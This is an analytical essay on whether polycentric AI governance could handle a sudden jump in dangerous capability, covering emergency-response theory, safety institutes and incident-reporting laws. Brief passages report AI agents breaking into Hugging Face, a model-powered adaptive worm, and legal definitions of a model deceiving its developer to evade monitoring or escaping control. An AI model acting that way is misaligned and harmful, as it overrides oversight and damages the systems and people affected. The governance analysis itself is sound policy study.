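# Could decentralized AI governance respond to a sudden jump in dangerous capability?

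## The question and the institutions involved

No single body governs advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments test the most capable systems through national institutes, a few legislatures have passed laws on reporting dangerous incidents, and the companies that build the systems follow their own safety rules. Suppose one of these companies finds in overnight tests that its newest model can break into hospital networks without human help, which no earlier model could do. Who else would learn of it that day, and who could act?

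A sudden capability jump is the appearance, within weeks or less, of an AI system that can do something dangerous that earlier systems could not. A jump can go unnoticed, since a model may have an ability for some time before a test reveals it. Governments took the possibility of such jumps seriously early on. When the UK set up the first state institute for testing advanced AI, it gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

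The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common superior cannot rely on one another's promises, and that they become safe only when they give a single sovereign the power to decide and enforce. Applied to emergencies, the Leviathan argument is that security requires one such authority. For AI, this would mean an authority that can order every company to stop and shut the data centres of any that refuse, because bodies that first have to persuade each other would act too late to prevent the harm. However, the ability to decide quickly is separate from the ability to enforce, since a committee might decide within hours and be ignored, while a government that everyone obeys might take a month to decide.

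AI governance in December 2026 is decentralized, meaning that many bodies with separate mandates coordinate without a common superior. Political scientists also call such an arrangement polycentric. Some of these bodies still have a great deal of power at home, and a government can have as much authority within its own borders as Hobbes wanted.

### The response chain

Any emergency response, whoever runs it, goes through five steps, which together make up the response chain:

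1. Detect: someone finds out that the system has the dangerous ability.
2. Warn: the finding reaches the people who can do something about it.
3. Decide: those people settle on a measure.
4. Act: they carry it out.
5. Keep the measure in place: it holds for as long as the danger lasts.

The first four steps have to fit into the time before the harm:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{warn}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

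Response time runs from the day the ability appears, so every day on which nobody tests for it uses up some of the time available. In an invented example, the harm would come after 14 days, while detection takes 5 days, the warning 3, the decision 10 and the action 2. The response would finish on day 20, six days late, and halving the time for action would save only one day. If the parties had agreed beforehand what to do, so that the decision took one day, they would finish on day 11. A pre-agreed trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that sets off a fixed response when it is met, is meant to shorten the decision stage.

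The fifth step is judged differently from the others because it has to last until the danger has passed. A company may withhold a model within an hour, then release it three months later when a competitor sells something similar.

The Leviathan argument concerns the last three steps. A sovereign cannot decide how to respond to a dangerous ability it has not heard about, and central power does not by itself make anyone look harder for such abilities.

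The chain resembles the ordinary procedure for a computer security incident. In October 2026 the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions. Its stages are prepare, detect, respond, recover and report, and the last includes notifying the government. A company following the guidance already controls the system, so it needs no separate stage for reaching a decision with others. But when the people who must act are outside the company, the warning has to come before most of the response, and the decision may well take longer than anything else.

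If the whole emergency lasts two weeks, the response has to rely on institutions that already exist when it begins. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London international affairs think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only when a crisis makes the consequences of inaction too severe. That may be right about the politics, but a body that governments create because of a two-week emergency can help only with the next one.

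### Three kinds of response

"Act" can mean quite different things, and the list of people who have to agree changes with it.

In a single-developer stop, one company withholds, shuts down or stops training one system. The company's managers can do this within hours if the model is still only on computers they control. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the managers can't shut those copies down.

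A general halt requires far more, because all developers able to build such a system must stop, across countries. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, are mostly American and Chinese, so a halt needs the consent of competing firms and, in practice, of two rival governments. Each has a reason to wait for the others, and a single refusal could undo the arrangement, since whoever continues gains from everyone else's restraint. The Leviathan argument is strongest for this kind of halt.

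A defensive response leaves the AI system alone and reduces the harm it can do, for example by repairing vulnerable software. For the hospitals, software makers would write the repairs and each hospital would install them. This would take work from thousands of people but little agreement among them, because a hospital that repairs its systems is safer even if others don't. The drawbacks are that so many people have to act and that some dangers have no fix.

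The kinds of measure also reinforce each other. If the company withholds its model, software makers have more time to repair the flaws before another company's model can find them, which in effect lengthens $T_{\text{harm}}$. The hospital case might therefore end well without a general halt, and existing institutions might be able to carry out the other measures even if none could bring about a halt.

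### The Network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, though several now use other names. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The plan for the network came from the Seoul Statement of May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed that statement and looked like possible members, but Kenya took the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

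The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance (shared ways to interpret tests) and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members described themselves as technical organisations. The statement contains nothing on emergencies, warnings between members, halting a model or joint decisions. The closest provision to a warning is a plan to share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so a member that discovers a jump in dangerous capability is free not to report it.

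The Network's members also have different kinds of national bodies. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, written while the Network was still forming, says that each country largely decides how its own institute should function. A warning from one member to another could therefore reach an enforcement agency or a research group.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The members have kept to that focus since. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, the British member, describes what they published after their San Diego meeting. They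 agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their objectives and make their results reproducible, and they listed open questions, including what information to share and what to hold back.

They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, a guide for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes, among other papers, a Canadian one on the open question of how much to share. The Canadian institute favoured being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive material, such as test data on chemical, biological or cyber threats.

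This helps indirectly in an emergency, because institutes that measure in the same way will believe each other's alarming results sooner, which shortens the first two steps of the chain. The Network has no mandate for the remaining three steps.

China is not a member. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes elsewhere (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and is a network of several Chinese institutions (IAPS, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*). A warning to Beijing would go by another route, such as direct contacts between governments or institutes. The British institute keeps the UK in touch with both the US and China, according to Taylor (2026) in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

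### The UK and US institutes and the EU's AI Office

The British institute was the first of its kind and a model for the others, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. By its own account, it tests leading models before their release, has more than 100 technical staff and spends £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

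In the 2023 paper, the UK government said it hoped the institute's tests would work as an early warning system. It also said that the institute is not a regulator, that it is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and that developers share information with it voluntarily. The institute's role is therefore to detect and warn, while ministers and companies decide what to do. This would still help a good deal in the hospital case, because a company whose model the institute is already testing would know whom to contact.

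The US government founded the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The newest name, recorded in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), follows President Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reports on the change's effects on the space agency in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

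CAISI's work has changed less than its name. It belongs to NIST, in the Department of Commerce, and evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets CAISI detect a dangerous ability about as early as an outsider can. It also examines Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had published that model's weights, so the company alone could no longer stop its use.

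One of the institute's tasks could conflict with emergency cooperation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute is to represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign government that wanted an American model taken off the market would be dealing with the same office that receives its technical warnings.

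Other parts of the US government have since taken up the same work. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the government then asks participating developers for access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Taking part is voluntary. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

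Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. If that account is right, two parts of one government found it hard to work together on testing even though both answer to a president who can reassign their staff.

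The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from both institutes because it enforces a law, the AI Act. It supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its leverage over a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou depends on that company wanting to sell in Europe.

### Summits and company frameworks

Heads of government and ministers have discussed AI at a series of summits: Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025, and New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026 (PTI, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026). Geneva is due to host the next in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates another in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The first four were six, nine and twelve months apart. A summit is therefore unlikely to fall at the right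 time to decide anything about a sudden capability jump, so the most that summits can contribute is agreement beforehand.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names the levels of risk it would regard as intolerable and the precautions it will take before a model reaches them. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those levels. On paper this is a pre-agreed trigger, and in the hospital case it is the only arrangement certain to be in place on the first morning. But the company that sets the threshold also runs the test against it, judges the result and can rewrite the framework. The framework also covers only that company, so a rival whose model gains the same capability a month later will be following its own.

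## Theory: the case for and against a central authority in emergencies

Hobbes's doubt about promises applies to rival developers that each follow a framework of their own, and later writers on emergencies added an argument about speed. Put together, the two give the Leviathan argument its full form:

1. In some emergencies, only hours or days pass between the moment the danger becomes visible and the harm.
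2. In some of these, one party that refuses to cooperate can undo what all the others do.
3. Parties without a common superior do not reliably keep their promises when breaking them pays.
4. Bodies that have to deliberate and agree first will decide too late.
5. Nobody can build an authority during the emergency, so it has to exist beforehand.
6. The harm such an authority would do through error or abuse is smaller than the harm it would prevent.

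If all six are true, security in such emergencies requires a standing authority that can decide and enforce. No single writer defends all six.

### Where the premises come from

The distrust of promises comes from Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His argument doesn't depend on most people being wicked. He thought people keep to the rules when they can do so safely, but without a common power, whoever keeps them is exposed to whoever doesn't. Appointing a commander for one war doesn't solve this, because the allies fall out again once the enemy has gone or some of them come to see the enemy as a friend. A temporary alliance is therefore bad at keeping a measure in place.

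Hobbes allowed the sovereign to be an assembly that decides by majority, but he preferred a monarch, partly for reasons that matter when time is short. A monarch can take advice from anyone, in secret, well before the time to act, and cannot disagree with himself, while a few absences can reverse an assembly's decision overnight. He added that assemblies in great danger appoint temporary dictators, who have taken their assemblies' power more often than regents have taken a child king's. Hobbes meant this as a point against assemblies, but it should also worry anyone who hopes to have a central authority only during an emergency.

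The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that general rules describe normal conditions and nobody can write a rule for an unforeseen emergency, so someone has to decide that the normal rules no longer apply. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the American law professors Posner and Vermeule leave out most of Schmitt's philosophy but keep the practical claim that legislatures and courts "come too late". They compare the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008. Both times, a visible event revealed a threat that few people understood, the experts disagreed, and legislators, aware of how little they knew, handed power to the executive. Posner and Vermeule think this is practically inevitable, and they see little sense in asking who should manage crises before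 asking who can.

The premises about time come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. He hypothesizes that technology will at some point produce capabilities like this, which make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

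Bostrom argues that in an unfavourable case the warning could be "as short as hours or days". Negotiators need time to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections and settle the details, and one government that holds out can delay them for decades. So the means of control would have to exist in advance. For this purpose he would accept a single superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on everyone else.

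The argument for a central authority is strong when the emergency requires a general halt, because each company has a reason to wait for the others to stop. Suppose that any of six companies in two rival countries could release the dangerous model within a fortnight. Their governments could still be arguing about inspections when the fortnight ran out. An authority with inspectors already in the data centres would only have to decide whether to order a halt. Companies that want to stop could also do so without losing the market to competitors.

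### How little time, and who is too slow

Bostrom's claim about lead time is about what could happen. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

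For AI, the time available to respond depends largely on where the model is. While it sits on the developer's own computers, the harm can't happen until the model is released, is stolen or escapes, which may take weeks. Once the weights are public, the time may be very short, and an authority over companies would be as powerless as the developer, because stopping the harm would mean watching everyone who owns suitable hardware. For the hardest cases, Bostrom describes a possible system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost under 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 a person each year. An authority that could deal with the fastest emergencies would therefore be far more drastic than an agency that licenses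 data centres, and the two need separate justifications.

Posner and Vermeule's own cases seem to support the claim that deliberation comes too late less strongly than their summary suggests. Congress authorised military force one week after the September 2001 attacks. In 2008 it passed the bank rescue about two weeks after the government proposed it, even though the House of Representatives voted down the first version. The final law gave the Treasury more power than it had requested, with more oversight. Two weeks would be too slow for some emergencies, but part of the executive's speed in 2008 came from powers Congress had already granted. The Federal Reserve made emergency loans to failing firms without waiting for the vote, because a 1932 statute already permitted them.

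Posner and Vermeule also write about the branches of one government. A president who can act within the hour may be able to stop an American company, but not a Chinese one. Executive speed therefore leaves a general halt to two quick decision-makers, in Washington and Beijing, with no authority above them. Hobbes described kingdoms as being in this situation. Bostrom's account of the Cold War shows how badly it can go. Both superpowers controlled their own arsenals and accepted that the danger was real, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

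### Deciding before the emergency

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry (2012), in *Thinking in an Emergency*, denies that clear thinking and rapid action conflict. She was arguing against the political scientist Clinton Rossiter, who held that the nuclear age is a "chronic emergency" in which people have to give up ever more power to presidents and prime ministers (Amy Frykholm, 2012, *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*). Scarry proposes instead that people deliberate beforehand and write the result into procedures they practise. In a *Boston Review* interview with David Johnson, she agreed that a surgeon can look calm in a frantic operation because the surgeon has rehearsed nine of the ten steps and has to invent only one. She also cites the Swiss law that obliges every citizen to build a fallout shelter at home or pay for a place in a public one.

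In an earlier essay on the attacks of September 2001, Scarry compared two of the hijacked planes. Air traffic controllers heard a hijacker say "we have some planes" 81 minutes before Flight 77 hit the Pentagon. Three fighters in Virginia received their first order an hour after that remark, set off towards New York, and reached Washington too late. The only successful defence that day came from the passengers of Flight 93, who fought their hijackers until the plane crashed in Pennsylvania, killing everyone on board. Scarry concluded that a distributed defence had worked where a centralized one had failed. The comparison covers only two planes, and Flight 93's passengers had learned by telephone what had happened to the others. It supports a more modest conclusion, that the people nearest a danger may act before a distant commander can, provided they know about it. With a dangerous AI model,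 those people are the developer's staff.

Scarry's essay also contains a good example in favor of central authority. After the crash at the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all aircraft to land, and 4,546 planes came down within three hours. No group of passengers could have done that. This general halt worked because one agency already had authority over everything in American airspace and because pilots land planes every day.

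The law professor Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, gives a further reason for fixed procedures. When his daughter lay in a coma after a fall, two nurses came to give her a transfusion. One read out the blood type on the bag and the other read out the type on her chart, then they swapped and read both again. They spent precious seconds on this because haste makes fatal mistakes more likely. Holmes concedes that such rules work best in situations that recur, and defenders of executive discretion deny that national emergencies do. He replies that responders still behave predictably under pressure. They freeze, fix on one threat and miss another, and are slow to admit an error.

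A sudden capability jump is new by definition, but the possible responses are much less new. A company can withhold the model, cut off outside access, secure the weights or warn software makers, and it can rehearse each of these without knowing which capability will emerge. Rehearsal can't remove the need to judge whether the danger has arrived. Schmitt has a point here, since even with a pre-agreed trigger, someone must decide whether its condition has been met. Stock exchanges that halt trading after a fixed fall in prices avoid this difficulty because everyone can see how far prices have fallen, whereas evaluators may disagree for days about whether a model can "break into hospital networks without human help".

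Vague thresholds also undermine cooperation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players share the cost of avoiding a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when players don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even if they understand the stakes and prefer the cooperative outcome. Mengesha thinks frontier developers face the same problem, because each is unsure what the others consider intolerable and what they would do about it. Mengesha therefore proposes that developers, cloud companies and government agencies file their if-then plans in a shared registry before any crisis.

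Even perfect rehearsal doesn't solve Hobbes's problem about promises. The nurses follow the procedure because both want the patient to live, but a company that has promised to stop may profit from continuing. Mengesha proposes that companies post bonds and forfeit them if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. This would provide some enforcement, though not much, and a public authority would have to hold the money and judge whether the company had broken its word.

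### One centre or many

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known case for having many centres of decision. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) summarises her argument that such polycentric arrangements can start to have effects at several scales at once, and that they let people try different policies and learn from the results. Ostrom was writing about problems like climate change, which leave years for learning. In a two-week emergency nobody has time to compare policies, so the benefit has to come from earlier experiments, for instance by institutes that have tried different ways of testing the same model.

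Computer security is a case closer to AI. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, specialists set up a coordination centre, and response teams then multiplied in different countries and industries. In 1990 a forum called FIRST connected these teams so they could exchange information across borders. Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, recommends the same approach for AI, building expertise in many places and then linking it. He was responding to a proposal by more than 30 governments to explore a new international institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. He admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need. This dependence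 strongly affects the arithmetic below.

Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to assess whether one international body should govern AI. They found that a central body has two advantages. It has more political power, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does, whose rules are strong enough that environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with them. It also saves small countries and charities the cost of attending many separate forums. The disadvantages are that central institutions are slow to set up and brittle afterwards, and that they face a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Two other considerations could go either way, namely whether participants can shop around for the most convenient forum and whether policies fit together. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of the body matters more than the principle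 of centralising, and that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

They use "slowness" to mean the time it takes to create an institution. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. A central body might decide quickly once it exists, so this doesn't refute the claim that a standing authority would be fast. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants that authority soon, because Bostrom's warning that nobody can improvise cooperation in a crisis applies equally to improvising a central authority.

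The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules is a more serious problem for the Leviathan argument. The states that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist global rules, so the countries with the data centres may refuse to join a body strong enough to close them. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement chose wide membership, weakening its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States still left.

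The premise that an authority would do less harm than it prevents is also the one with the least support. Hobbes defended it by arguing that the worst that subjects suffer under any government is hardly noticeable beside civil war. But without a central authority, AI would still have institutes, laws and company rules that all work to some degree, so the authority has to be better than those, not just better than civil war. Posner and Vermeule compare an authority with working institutions in *Terror in the Balance*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*, they accept that an executive with a free hand may exploit an emergency, but argue that courts and legislatures would still do worse because they lack speed, flexibility and expertise. Whether strong central governments do better in emergencies has to be tested with cross-country data.

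Bostrom offers no overall verdict on a world government, and he lists its dangers himself. It would be a single point of failure, and if an extreme ideology or a special interest captured it, people might never get the chance to show that another arrangement worked better. He suggests that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates. This would make abuse harder, but it would also bring back some of the delay and the chance of a veto that the central authority was meant to remove.

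A central authority can be captured without becoming tyrannical. Cihon and colleagues note that a single institution gives lobbyists one place to go, although they add that powerful companies and states can also do well under many institutions, because they can afford to send people to all of them. An authority may also want the dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom recounts how Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger of a nuclear chain reaction. The warning reached the top of a powerful government, which responded with a years-long effort to build the bomb as fast as it could. A government that learns of a model able to break into any network may feel a similar temptation.

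### Best shot and weakest link

Whether many independent bodies are a strength depends on the task. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed this in 1983 with the example of a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the dike. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on the worst builder. He called this a weakest-link problem. When several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough, so only the best effort counts. This is a best-shot problem. In other cases the contributions add up.

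Detecting a sudden capability jump is a best-shot problem, because the world finds out if any one body notices and speaks up. A general halt is a weakest-link problem, because it fails if any one developer carries on. Bostrom describes another weakest-link problem when he writes that, with a sufficiently dangerous biological technology, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to leave its citizens unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralized system fails only if all its parts break at once, but this applies to detection and not to a general halt.

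Individual efforts at defense mostly add up, since each hospital that repairs its software reduces the damage. Hobbes's explanation of why bees and ants live together without a ruler suggests why this needs no sovereign. One of his reasons was that their common good is the same as their private good. This is also true for a hospital that installs a repair, but not for a developer that halts while its rivals continue.

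### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose $n$ independent evaluators each notice a dangerous ability in time with probability $d$, and $m$ developers each comply with a halt, independently, with probability $c$. A network without a superior succeeds with probability

$$P_{\text{network}} = \left[1-(1-d)^n\right]\times c^m$$

With four evaluators and $d = 0.5$, the chance that all of them miss the ability is $0.5^4$, about 6%, so the network detects it in 94% of cases. With six developers and $c = 0.9$, all six comply in $0.9^6$, or 53%, of cases. The network needs both detection and full compliance, so it succeeds in about 50% of cases. Suppose instead that a single authority detects the ability with probability 0.7, because it is better equipped than any one evaluator, and enforces the halt on everyone with probability 0.9. It succeeds in 63% of cases.

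Pre-agreed triggers could make the network more likely to succeed than the authority. If they raise each developer's probability of complying from 0.9 to 0.98, the chance that at least one of the six defects falls from 47% to 11%, and the network succeeds in 83% of cases. The network would match the authority at a compliance probability of about 0.94.

| Arrangement | Danger detected | All six stop | Both |
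|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| One authority | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Network with pre-agreed triggers | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| The same, if all evaluators rely on one developer's disclosure | 50% | 89% | 44% |
| Four evaluators reporting to one enforcing authority | 94% | 90% | 84% |

The fourth row shows what happens when the evaluators are only nominally independent. If all four learn about the model from the same company's disclosure, they all notice the jump or all miss it, so four detect no more than one would. Detection falls to 50%, and the success rate of the network with triggers falls to 44%. Komaitis warns about this dependence. Dependence between companies, however, can improve compliance. If the six companies always acted alike, each with the original 0.9 probability of stopping, a halt would hold in 90% of cases instead of 53%. An agreement that each will stop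 if the others do might come closer to that, provided the companies could see one another's conduct.

An authority over developers does not need a monopoly on testing, so the last row separates the two, which the Leviathan argument tends to combine. If the authority covers only four of the six companies, and the other two each comply with probability 0.9, its chance of success falls from 63% to 51%. Stopping a single developer requires only one company to comply, so four independent evaluators and a company that complies with probability 0.9 succeed in 84% of cases, with no authority and no triggers.

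The theoretical result therefore depends on how many evaluators are truly independent, how likely the least willing developer is to stop, how many developers there are, and how much of the field an authority would control. These values cannot be derived from theory, and small changes in them can reverse the result. For example, an authority that detected the danger with probability 0.95 would succeed in 86% of cases and beat the network with triggers. The probabilities also depend on the time available, because a developer that agrees to stop after a month has not complied in a two-week emergency.

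The comparison so far assumes that every alarm is true. Suppose instead that each evaluator raises a false alarm with probability 0.05 in a round of tests where nothing is wrong. At least one of the four will then do so in $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%, of these rounds, against 5% for a single authority with the same error rate. If a real jump occurs in one round out of twenty, only about one in five rounds with an alarm involves a real danger. Companies that have halted for nothing several times will be less inclined to halt again, and Mengesha makes the same point about false positives and credibility. Requiring two evaluators to agree cuts false alarms to about 1.4% of rounds, but it also cuts detection from 94% to 69%. The figure for the network with triggers falls to 61%, just under the authority's 63%. It may be better to match the measure to the degree of confirmation. One alarm could oblige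 the developer to withhold its model for a few days, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while a general halt would wait until a second evaluator found the same thing.

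## Legal texts: who must be warned, and how fast

A second evaluator can confirm an alarm only if someone gives it the model to test. The developer's own staff run the first tests, so on the first morning of the hospital case they may be the only people who know. How soon anyone else hears depends partly on reporting laws, which set different deadlines and start them at different events.

### Who can notice a jump

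Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, work by arrangement with the developer, and so do the British and American institutes. In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains safety test results, and a company that used no outside evaluator has to justify that. California has adopted standards for independent audits of AI, which the governor calls the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

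All these outsiders depend on the company to show them the model, and they may never see one that it uses only internally. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this problem to grow because developers are likely to be the first users of their own models, internal models will mostly be more capable than public ones, and staff may run the internal ones with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running partly on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

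Anyone can test a model with published weights, but its developer no longer sees what people do with it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026, without needing a developer's permission, that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices.

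A company's employees can also raise the alarm when its managers don't. The European code lists not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities as one sign of a healthy company, and California accepts reports from certain employees. In the hospital case, such reports may be the only way a government would learn of the model against the company's wishes.

### The reporting duties

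California's law, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", and the definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, recognise four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
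3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act has essentially the same four kinds but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

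China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China brought into force in November 2025, cover all network operators, not only AI companies. They have by far the shortest deadlines in the table.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient pass it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, to countries with a confidentiality agreement |
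| California, SB 53 | One of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | The statute names only state bodies and the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | To "other governmental entities", with no express mention of foreign ones |
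| China, cybersecurity rules | An incident that harms networks or data, above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority | No provision for it |

The European deadlines are shortest for harm that can spread. A company has two days to report that its model helped disrupt a power grid and ten to report that it contributed to a death. It has five days to report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has used them yet. In California, a company does not have to report the same theft until someone is hurt, which may be months later.

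The European two-day period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If unknown attackers shut down a hospital, investigators may need weeks to trace the attack to a particular model, and none of that time counts. The company's first report must then describe the chain of events and any action it recommends to the authorities, which could help them decide sooner. California requires the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. A company can write that in an hour, but it would hardly give an official enough information to choose a measure.

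### An ability that has harmed nobody

No rule in the table requires a company to tell a government promptly that an unreleased model has gained a particular dangerous ability if nobody has been harmed. In the hospital case, the model breaks into a mock network because its testers told it to. Nobody is injured, the weights stay where they are and the model deceives no one, so SB 53 does not require a report. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it requires a critical safety incident as well as an imminent risk. The same holds for New York and for Illinois, whose SB 315 uses an identical definition, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

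Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency office, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, criticises the reporting regimes more generally for not reliably ensuring that companies report incidents, that independent experts investigate them or that other developers learn from them. Its recommendations include reporting near misses, covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, preserving specified data, and piloting legal protection for companies that come forward early.

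These changes would have brought the Hugging Face break-in under the American laws, but they might still leave out the hospital model. The European code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a similar definition. The successful test was on a mock network and never put a real hospital in danger. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would cover it, because it would base reporting on what would most change a government's understanding of the risks, including signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking.

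The EU currently comes closest to such a duty. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This requirement depends only on what the model can do, but a company can show that its model has reached that level without mentioning any danger to hospital networks.

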